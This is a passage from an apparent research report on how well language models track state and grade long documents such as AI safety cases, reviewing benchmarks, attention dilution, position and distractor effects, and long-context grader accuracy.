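Some kinds of change are harder to follow than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts state-tracking problems into four levels. The levels' names come from algebra, but a line of code can illustrate each one.

| Level | Example | What decides the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
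| R-trivial | `let x = 4` | the only value x ever receives |
| Aperiodic | `x = 2` | the last value assigned to x |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | every change since x last received a fresh value |
| General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | the same, plus the history of every variable that x was swapped with |

If x is set to 4, then 9, then 12, a reader who misses the 9 still gets the right answer, because the problem only requires retrieving the last assignment. If x starts at 4 and the text then adds 5 and adds 3, a reader who misses the first addition gets 7 instead of 12. To measure this difference, the researchers counted the steps at which changing a value could change the result. In a typical problem, these made up 8% of steps at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones.

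All four versions of each problem come from one sequence, with the same number of variables and changes in the same places, so differences between levels come from the kind of change rather than the amount of text. The sequences contain up to 64,000 changes. Each sequence appears in six forms, including program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and people moving between rooms.

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10K and 64K tokens, or roughly 15 to 100 pages, which is much shorter than a 500-page safety case. Chance was nearly zero on the hardest problems because the models had to write out the final values instead of choosing from a list.

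Smaller open models also did much better when a problem was worded like a RULER needle test than when the same problem was worded as a question about spreadsheet cells. A good score in one format is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in another, and a safety case doesn't resemble any of the six formats.

### Whether a grader could use code instead

Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code to track the cups. They wanted to test what models can do with their own internal representations, which many less structured tasks require. A short program could apply every swap in the list without a mistake, and current models write such programs easily, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well a grader that can run programs would do.

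The objection is right about Cups and Coins, where every instruction has the same form, but it is weaker for documents. A safety case might say that the operator "shortened the warning time by a fifth after the March trial, except at night". Before a program can apply that change, the model has to find the sentence, recognise it as a change and record it correctly. The program then applies the recorded changes reliably, but it can't apply any that the model overlooked.

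The LEAPS results are probably too pessimistic for a grader that lists the changes and then runs a program over the list. They apply more directly to a grader that reads the whole document and answers in a single call, as many simple grading set-ups do.

### What a document grader needs

A grader has to check claims against scattered evidence. MRCR, GraphWalks and LongBench v2 come closest to testing this, and the scores on MRCR and GraphWalks' parent questions are encouraging. But all three benchmarks specify what the model should look for, so they don't show whether it would compare two details unprompted, such as the date of the recordings and the date the helicopter base opened.

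A grader also has to apply later revisions to earlier statements. Many revisions replace a value, as when issue 2 of the case changes the warning time from two minutes to 90 seconds. StateBench suggests that models handle these well, since only the latest statement counts. Other revisions depend on earlier statements. A change note might add ten seconds to whatever the warning time was, or make the backup radar the main one, so that every later sentence about "the main radar" refers to different equipment. These correspond to StateBench's two harder levels. A real case has far fewer such changes than a StateBench problem, which should help, but they are far apart and worded differently.

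The LEAPS task that most resembles revision control uses real software projects. The model sees some files and a long series of edits, and has to reproduce three to five lines as they stand after the last edit. The average score over all models and lengths up to 128K was 30%. Many of those models are small, so the leading models will have done better.

The hardest requirement is to notice what doesn't fit. Another LEAPS task swaps two neighbouring edits that depend on each other in a series of edits to a software project, and the model has to find the pair. The average score was 29%, again with small models included. Even this is easier than review, because the model is told that there is exactly one fault and what kind it is, while a safety case may contain several faults of different kinds, or none. Since every series in the task has a fault, the scores also don't measure how often a model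 would report one in a sound document.

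## Why accuracy falls as the input grows

The simplest reason a model grades a long document badly is that it received only part of the document. Even when the model receives the whole document, the extra text can reduce accuracy in several ways, though the evidence for some of them comes only from small or old models.

### When the text does not fit

The document shares the context window with instructions, tool definitions and earlier messages, so it may not fit even if it is shorter than the window. The software around the model determines what happens when it doesn't fit.

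Refusing to grade a document that is too long is the safest response because it produces no verdict that someone could misread. Claude's API rejects an oversized request outright instead of silently cutting it, according to Inventive HQ's *How to fix prompt is too long*, a third-party guide. In the chat application, the user gets a message suggesting fewer or smaller files, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*.

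Cutting the text is more dangerous. Anthropic notes that chat applications can drop the oldest text first. If a reviewer put the grading criteria in the first message and the safety case in later ones, such an application would drop the criteria first. Other software cuts out the middle, as Huang and colleagues did in ATLAS. That would keep a safety case's introduction and conclusions but remove much of its evidence. The grader could then miss a contradiction, or mark a test report as missing when the software had deleted it. The software's developer decides whether it warns the user, and the verdict may not show that any text was cut.

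The remaining option is to summarise earlier text, which Anthropic calls compaction and recommends as the main strategy for long conversations. The chat application does this automatically on paid plans when code execution is on, so a reviewer may not notice. In the air traffic example, a summary of the test report would probably mention the 10,000 encounters but could easily omit the date of the recordings.

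People who use the programming interface can check whether any of the document was left out, because every response reports how many tokens the request used. If a safety case of 333,000 tokens registers as 200,000, some of it is missing. With prompt caching, which saves money by reusing stored input, Anthropic splits the input count into three figures that the user has to add up.

### Attention spread over more tokens

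Language models draw on earlier text through an operation called attention. To produce each new token, the model gives every token in the input a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from all the tokens. The usual formula for the weights is called softmax:

weight of token t = exp(sₜ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ), where sₜ is the score of token t and the sum runs over all tokens j

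Every token adds to the sum, so extra text reduces the relevant token's weight even if its score stays the same. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and n other tokens each score 0. The relevant token's weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n), where e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

| Other tokens (n) | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 128,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

This effect is called attention dilution. To keep a weight of 73% with a million other tokens, the relevant token would need a lead of about 14.8 instead of 10. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. This suggests a simple fix, which is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. In the toy example, a lead that starts at 10 and grows this way gives the relevant token a weight of 83% at a million tokens.

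*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) demonstrates the repair on the card game SET, using a small attention layer with hand-set weights. The sharpness setting that was best for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, while one that adapted to the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. But sharper attention can't correct wrong scores. In a test with 4,096 items, attention that put all its weight on the top score was right only 36.3% of the time, because tiny errors in the scores put the wrong item on top.

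Real models differ from the toy, mostly in ways that help them. They run many copies of the operation, called heads, in each of many layers, and one head may pick out a passage that the others miss. Training can also produce leads much larger than 10. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), YaRN, a method for extending context windows, adjusts the sharpness of attention based on the length of the text. Other designs ignore most tokens. A model that reasons before it answers can copy out the passage it needs.

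The toy model understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes all the other tokens are equally irrelevant. A near match that scores 9 takes as much weight as about 8,100 tokens that score 0, so ten near matches take away as much weight as about 81,000 unrelated tokens.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution inside a 0.6-billion-parameter model that they trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) and 0.2% with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). In one important layer, the right document's share of the output fell from 91% to 1%. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on plenty of information, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

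Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy on the largest collection from 0.2% to about 17%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 most promising documents raised it to 18.8%. Both changes were designed to counter dilution, so their success is good evidence that it caused much of the drop in accuracy.

The same researchers gave the task to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, and its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. This is weak evidence of dilution in commercial models, because the drop probably has more to do with the documents. A conventional search system compares each document with the question separately, so dilution across documents can't affect it, yet its accuracy fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The largest collection contained 24 deliberately similar wrong documents for each question, while the smallest averaged about one for every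 four questions.

### Position in the text

Accuracy can also depend on where information appears in the input. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested whether models could retrieve important information placed at various points in a long input. Models did well when the information was near the beginning or the end and much worse when it was in the middle, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve.

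Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that models of the standard design have this bias before any training. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the earliest tokens can influence the answer by the most routes, while the last token influences it directly. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, instead traces the curve to training. Tasks that need information from far back in the input favour the beginning, tasks that need recent information favour the end, and a mixture of the two produces the U shape. The explanations are compatible, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome.

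Newer models seem to have overcome the drop in accuracy for information in the middle of the input, at least in simple retrieval. In 2025, Chroma tested 18 models with a needle placed at 11 different positions and found no notable difference in performance between positions. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the eight-needle test are near perfect, so its accuracy can't be much lower in the middle on that task.

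*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a test closer to how a grader uses its criteria. The researchers placed a rule at one of five positions in an instruction file and checked whether coding agents followed it. They found no U-shaped effect of position, although they could not rule out a small one.

Position still mattered when models had to copy a whole text exactly. Chroma asked models to reproduce a long run of one repeated word containing one odd word, such as "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". Claude and GPT models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start. So a grader that can find a passage anywhere in a safety case might still check the later chapters less accurately, though none of these experiments tested grading.

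### Passages that resemble the answer

Chroma's report also has the most detailed tests of distractors. The company benefits if people believe long inputs are unreliable, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out short passages so that a model doesn't have to read whole documents. It has published its code but gives most results as charts without exact figures.

In one experiment, Chroma asked models for the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate. The needle gave the answer, to write every week. Chroma then added distractors, such as the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, and advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss in accuracy grew with the length of the input. The GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude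 Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer.

Either reaction would be a problem in a grader, which might accept a test result for an earlier version of the software as evidence for the current one, or wrongly report that the evidence is missing. Something like the second error happened in another of Chroma's experiments. Models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the model families did better with the short version. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

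Chroma also found that models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. It had expected the reverse, because an inserted needle interrupts a coherent text, and it offers no firm explanation. Perhaps the needle is harder to pick out when the text around it makes sense. A safety case is a coherent text, so tests with disordered padding may overstate how well models would do on a real one.

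How much harm a distractor does depends on the task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra maths problems did little damage when a model had to solve one problem and ignore the rest. Extra examples did more damage when the model had to work out a rule from examples, because each one suggested a different rule. Some of the largest losses came from presenting the same information in an order that broke up the chain of reasoning. Safety cases often do this by putting a claim in one chapter and its evidence in an appendix.

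Added text lowers accuracy through its content as well as its length. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and led models to write longer reasoning, but longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. The models apparently treated the similar passages as useful information.

The newest models Chroma tested were from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generation. GPT-6 Astra's results on the eight-needle test show that the best models now have little trouble with near-identical passages when they are told exactly which one to find, but a grader's instructions often can't specify the passage.

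### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs would still hurt a model's performance if it could find everything it needed. They split short problems, such as school maths and multiple-choice questions, into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any mistake as a failure.

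When essays were added to lengthen the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as it did without the essays. But its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%, so some of the errors can't be failures of retrieval.

The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% of accuracy on every task at 30,000 tokens. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the models gave it no attention. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

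| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, change | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three values from a list | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Dilution and distraction can't explain these losses, because the filler received no weight. Only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Models track each token's position, and Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work that attributes such problems to how training covers different positions. But distance isn't the whole explanation. When they put blank space before the evidence, keeping the evidence right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

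The commercial models in the study lost much less accuracy than the two small ones. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 3.1 on code, 1 on multiple-choice questions and nothing on the adding task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths and lost up to 3.9 on the other tasks. The results for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for adding and code are identical, including the starting score. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation for the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input, so "perfect retrieval" applies only to the small models.

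### Shorter reasoning and fewer checks

More recent models reason at length before they answer, and irrelevant text can shorten that reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, first alone and then after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
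|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed commercial model of the five, lost the least accuracy. It solved 10 fewer problems out of 400, which could be chance, and its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions did not drop.

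The models still identified the task correctly. In the traces the researchers read, one model's reasoning included a brief remark that the plays were irrelevant and then moved on. Most of the lost reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work. To test this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in front, and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front.

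Irrelevant text also made the model more confident. When Qwen3-32B rated partial solutions that it had written without any padding, it gave the highest confidence rating to 62% of them. That rose to 90% of the same solutions when 16,000 irrelevant tokens were placed in front. If graders behave the same way, a grader's stated confidence could rise with document length while its accuracy falls.

Asking for more effort helped only some of the models. A prompt that demanded maximum thoroughness raised Gemma 4's accuracy after Shakespeare from 67.0% to 70.9%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

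### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues propose shortening the input. The model first recites the relevant evidence from the long text, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The shorter input cannot explain all of the gain, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays to remove.

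GPT-4o gained less from the method. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32K tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128K. On another, the method made no difference at 128K.

A result from Rodionov and colleagues supports the same idea. They took Gemma 4's reasoning on the problems that followed Shakespeare's plays and told the model to check everything again. Accuracy reached 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone.

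A grader has difficulty knowing what to recite. The method suits a narrow question, such as whether the test report supports the claim of a two-minute warning, because the model can copy out the claim and the relevant results. It is much less useful for finding a fault nobody suspects. A grader that recited only the test results would leave out the description of the airspace, including the helicopter base. Splitting the document into pieces also shortens the input, but it too can separate passages that belong together.

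### What long-context training costs

The way developers train models for long inputs may itself make them perform worse. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared short-context and long-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. The researchers did not test a 24th comparison for significance because the long-context version had done better.

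These comparisons suggest that a model built for long inputs may be somewhat worse at everything else. They all used short questions, so they don't show that accuracy falls as the input grows. The long-context versions had also had extra training, which might explain some of the difference.

To isolate the effect, the researchers trained small models from scratch on the same amount of text from the same books, changing only the length of the passages. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge peaked with passages of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The researchers suggest this happens because a model learns fewer facts when it can look them up in the text it is given. They also fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions that came with relevant documents. The models got better at using helpful documents, but worse at answering without documents and easier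 to mislead with false ones.

That last effect could matter for safety cases, whose writers want the reader to accept their claims. A grader that relies heavily on the text it is given might accept a false statement about how often a component fails, for example, even if it learned the correct figure in training. This is speculation so far. The largest models that the researchers trained from scratch had 750 million parameters, and developers of leading models may be able to avoid the drawback with more or better training.

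### Which causes apply to the newest models

None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Recent models still do worse on some longer inputs. Claude Mythos 5, for example, scored lower on GraphWalks' harder questions at 1M tokens than at 256K. But as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger graph, so the drop may come from harder questions as well as from length. For most of the causes, the evidence from commercial models is older or much weaker than the evidence from small models.

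| Cause | Small or older models | More recent commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Text beyond the window | established | established, because every model has a limit |
| Attention dilution | measured directly in a 0.6-billion-parameter model | not measured directly |
| Position in the middle | clear in 2023 | no notable effect on simple retrieval in 2025 |
| Distractors | established | established for 2025 models, but GPT-6 Astra copes well when told exactly what to find |
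| Irrelevant text | large losses | small or no loss in Gemini 3 Flash |
| Long-context training | worse on short questions | not tested |

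## How accurately models grade when the text is long

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well models answer questions or solve problems. Studies of how accurately models grade long inputs use two set-ups that people often confuse.

In some studies, the grader judges a short answer against a long source, such as a one-paragraph reply to a question about a 100-page report. The grader can take the source as correct and only has to find the passages relevant to the answer. In other studies, the grader judges the long text itself, so any page may contain a fault. Checking one claim in a safety case against a test report resembles judging a short answer, while accepting or rejecting the whole case means judging a long text.

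### Short answers judged against long sources

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, which are graders whose judgments developers use to train other models. They took questions, long sources and reference answers from existing datasets, had several language models answer each question, and scored the answers with an automatic metric. The grader must pick the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs and rank the answers in 900 sets of two to four. The sources run to 128K tokens.

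To get clear differences in quality, the researchers deliberately made many of the answers worse. In half of the pairs, both answers come from the same model, but with its input altered, for example by cutting part of the source or adding thousands of tokens of distracting text. The better answer in a pair typically scores 40% to 80% higher than the worse one.

The first tests covered four open models on two of the tasks, questions about a single document and artificial reasoning problems. On sources under 1K tokens, most of the models did well, and the best came close to 100% on the document questions. At 4K tokens, or about six pages, all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The smaller models were not much worse than the larger ones. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well on long inputs as models with 70 billion.

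### Why scores below chance suggest broken output

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128K tokens, while random guessing would be right about half the time. Picking the worse answer every time would require telling the two answers apart, so it is much more likely that the model's replies contained no usable verdict, which counts as wrong.

Unusable replies can explain scores between 0% and 50%. If half of a grader's replies are unusable and it guesses in the rest, it will score about 25%. Tang and colleagues also attribute the below-chance scores to replies in the wrong format.

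The graders' replies to long inputs had two common failures. Some replies ignored the required format or judged the answers without regard to the source. In others, the explanation contradicted the verdict, for instance by praising one answer and then choosing the other. A program that extracts only the verdict would miss this contradiction, so a regulator who uses a grader should keep the explanations and check them against the verdicts.

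Results for pairs from all the tasks show how much the pattern depends on the model. The scores are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Grader | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 44 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 48 | 35 | 23 | 45 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |

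Gemma 2's zeros are due to its context window of about 8,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% at 4K here but below 50% at that length on the two tasks in the first test, so the sharp drop at 4K is not a general limit, even for that model.

Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the longest sources, probably more because of the tasks than because length helps. In the benchmark as a whole, questions about a single document make up 45% of the items at 128K but 4% at 4K. This change in the mix may hide a loss of accuracy.

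Another weakness is that the labels come from automatic metrics instead of expert verdicts. For summaries, the metric is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. A good summary in different words can score lower than a poor one that copies phrases. The large gaps between the answers in each pair reduce this risk, but a grader may sometimes be marked wrong for a correct judgment.

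Judging answers against a source can be hard even when the source is short. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,000 pairs of answers with sources of up to nearly 10K tokens. The models had to check first whether a refusal to answer was justified, then compare the answers on faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness, in that order, moving to the next criterion only if the answers tied. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 55.3%. A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25%.

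### The retest with newer models

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested much newer graders on 243 Long-RewardBench pairs with sources of 4K to 64K tokens. The study is mainly about decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. One of them, Kev-4B, has 4 billion parameters and accepts at most about 64K tokens. The table covers the 216 pairs that fit within that limit, with the number of pairs in brackets.

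| Grader | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 62.5 |

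GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% with no clear downward trend, while Kev-4B fell from 78% to 44%. The scores in the last length column are weak evidence because they come from only nine pairs, so a single verdict changes a score by 11 points. GPT-5.6 without reasoning got eight of the nine right, and Kev-4B got four. Even in the larger groups, a score of 80% could be off by 10 to 12 points either way.

Kev-4B dropped 22 points between 4K and 32K. Malformed replies can't explain this, because Kev-4B is a decision model and always picks one of the options. It got worse at choosing, though harder items may account for some of the drop.

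Two other decision models in the study show how a context limit can look like poor judgement. Microsoft Decision-1 and d1-ultra have 32K-token windows, so they rejected most of the longer inputs and scored about 46% over all 243 pairs. On the pairs they answered, Decision-1 scored 70.4% and d1-ultra scored 73.8%. Comparisons of graders should therefore report the share of unanswered items separately from accuracy on the answered ones.

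Invalid verdicts and failed calls seem to have become rare in the best models. They made up at most 0.32% of the total for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, although most inputs in the study were short.

The retest reuses the original labels, which came from an automatic metric, so the 81% measures agreement with that metric. Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, a set of short answers that are objectively right or wrong, compared with about 72% here. Wrong labels would lower every grader's score and may explain part of that gap.

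### Training graders for long sources

Training a grader for long inputs requires examples with reliable verdicts, but existing graders are least reliable on long inputs. Tang and colleagues therefore collect the verdicts on short inputs. They select the passages that matter for a question and have a strong model judge the answers using only those passages. Then they put the discarded text back, up to the target length, and train the grader on the longer text with the same verdict.

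The next stage of training aims to reduce explanations that contradict verdicts. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. Training then rewards explanations that fit the consensus and penalises those that don't. The two stages took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs for each model.

After training, Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 87.0% of the time at 128K tokens, up from 25.2% before. At 4K it improved only from 53.9% to 60.3%. Since 25.2% is far below chance, much of the gain at 128K probably came from more replies containing a usable verdict, though the model must also judge answers well to score 87%. Training lowered this model's accuracy on short inputs from 81.5% to 78.1% on an older benchmark. The other models in the study kept or slightly improved their short-input scores.

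Tang and colleagues report that their small trained graders match Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini does little better than chance on this benchmark. Averaged over pairs and rankings, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 43.9% and Gemini 40.9%, while random guessing would give 37.5%.

*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has graders judge a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, which is closer to what a reviewer does. LRBench contains more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic peer review, annotated for violations of six principles, including logical correctness, factual consistency and groundedness in the source. The best available graders struggled to find subtle reasoning errors in long inputs.

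The researchers also trained a grader, Judge-R1, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Judge-R1 searches for relevant material over several turns and did consistently better than graders that reply in a single turn. Safety case reviewers also have to go back and forth between documents, so a grader that can search is a more natural fit than one that has to answer at once.

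### Long texts judged against expert verdicts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on long texts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items with reference judgements from human annotators, most of them specialists. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, or 14 pages, while earlier benchmarks for graders mostly used texts of a few hundred tokens. The table gives the average accuracy over all the graders and kinds of instructions tested.

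| Dataset | Texts | Items | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Chinese research reports | 200 | 18,013 | 64.6% |
| RealDeepResearch | research reports with tables and figures | 640 | 10,131 | 44.6% |
| SurGE | surveys of computer science topics | 82 | 28,758 | 56.5% structure, 53.8% content |
| WritingPreferenceBench | creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | 57.8% |
| VerifyBench | long worked answers | 316 | 3,053 | 67.4% |
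| MA | medical review articles | 180 | 4,764 | 49.8% |

On VerifyBench, the grader decides whether the final answer is correct. On the other datasets, it compares two texts, and accuracy is how often its preference matches the experts'. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy averaged 56.4% overall, and the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 67.4%.

When a grader gives two reports the same score, it is marked wrong unless the experts also scored them equally, so coarse scores can push accuracy below 50%. A finer scale can reduce ties and raise accuracy. In Subramanian's study, graders scored 16 short answers to each prompt. When Opus 5.5 used a scale of 1 to 6, about ten of the 16 answers tied for its highest score on average, and its top choice was correct 67.3% of the time. When it used a scale of 1 to 100, only about two tied, and its top choice was correct 90.7%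 of the time.

The experts also disagreed with each other on DeepResearch Bench, where agreement between them was 68.4%. Graders with a list of criteria matched the experts' average verdict 70.8% of the time. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but those graders seem to have been about as close to the experts as the experts were to one another, so 100% agreement is the wrong standard for this dataset.

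Presentation order affected many verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 78.7% of cases. Kimi K2.6 did so in only 10.6%, but it agreed with the experts just 55.9% of the time. Swapping the order can expose an unreliable grader, but a grader that passes this test may still be wrong.

Two cases show how a long text can mislead a grader. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on simulation software in general, with only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. In the other, the question was about Streamable HTTP, a new technique from Anthropic, but the answer described an older kind of streaming. The grader treated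 the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

A tidy safety case that neglects its main hazard could win a high mark in the same way.

### Mixed effects of rubrics and reference texts

Chen and colleagues gave the graders four kinds of prompts. Some contained only the task, and others added a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference text such as a correct answer or an expert's report, or both. The creative writing dataset has no reference texts, so the last column gives the fairer comparison.

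| Instructions | All datasets | Without creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| With a rubric | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| With a reference text | not tested | 58.7% |
| With both | not tested | 57.9% |

These averages differ only slightly, but the effects on single datasets were large. A reference text raised accuracy on VerifyBench from 54.9% to 81.7%, because the grader could compare the final answer with the correct one. A rubric raised accuracy on DeepResearch Bench from 54.8% to 70.8%, but rubrics lowered accuracy on the medical articles and on the content of the surveys.

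The same rubric can make a model more accurate on one criterion and less accurate on another. With a rubric, GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging the surveys' structure rose from 41.9% to 71.5%, while its accuracy in judging their content fell from 32.9% to 20.3%. Its content rankings also correlated negatively with the experts' (−0.34), so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order. Unlike the zeros on Long-RewardBench, these low scores seem to reflect a real preference that the experts didn't share.

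With both a rubric and a reference text added, some inputs no longer fitted the graders' context windows. Chen and colleagues counted those cases as wrong, along with refusals to grade reports about criminal law. These failures occurred mostly in a few combinations of model, instructions and dataset, but they may partly explain why both aids together did no better than a reference text alone.

A regulator has no reference text for a new safety case. The closest substitute would be an accepted case for a similar system, but a grader might mark the new case down even for justified differences. A rubric is easier to supply, but these results don't show that it would help, so each criterion needs its own test against expert verdicts.

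### Whether longer texts got worse verdicts

Chen and colleagues also split each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger graders across the groups. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. It peaked in the second-shortest group on DeepResearch Bench, did not fall with length on creative writing, and showed no consistent trend on the medical articles.

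Where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause, because the longer items contain different texts. SurGE has four surveys on each topic. A person wrote one, two elaborate AI systems wrote one each, and a simple system wrote the fourth. The simple system's surveys average 2,156 tokens. The length of a comparison is the average length of its two surveys. Based on the average for each kind of survey, comparisons that include the simple system are under 25,000 tokens long, and all others are over 32,000. If the simple system's surveys were clearly the worst, the shorter comparisons were also easier to judge. On VerifyBench, long worked answers may belong to harder problems.

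### Fewer errors marked in longer texts

Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, avoid this problem by giving graders the same text in inputs of different lengths. They used translations in which human annotators had already marked the errors, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to mark them too. The graders saw the translations in short segments (103 tokens on average, including the original text), as whole documents (507 tokens), or in batches of five documents (2,713 tokens).

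All three models marked fewer errors in the longer inputs, whereas a grader unaffected by length would mark the same errors each time. The researchers also used the marked errors to rank translation systems, and for Haiku and GPT-4o these rankings became less accurate as the inputs grew.

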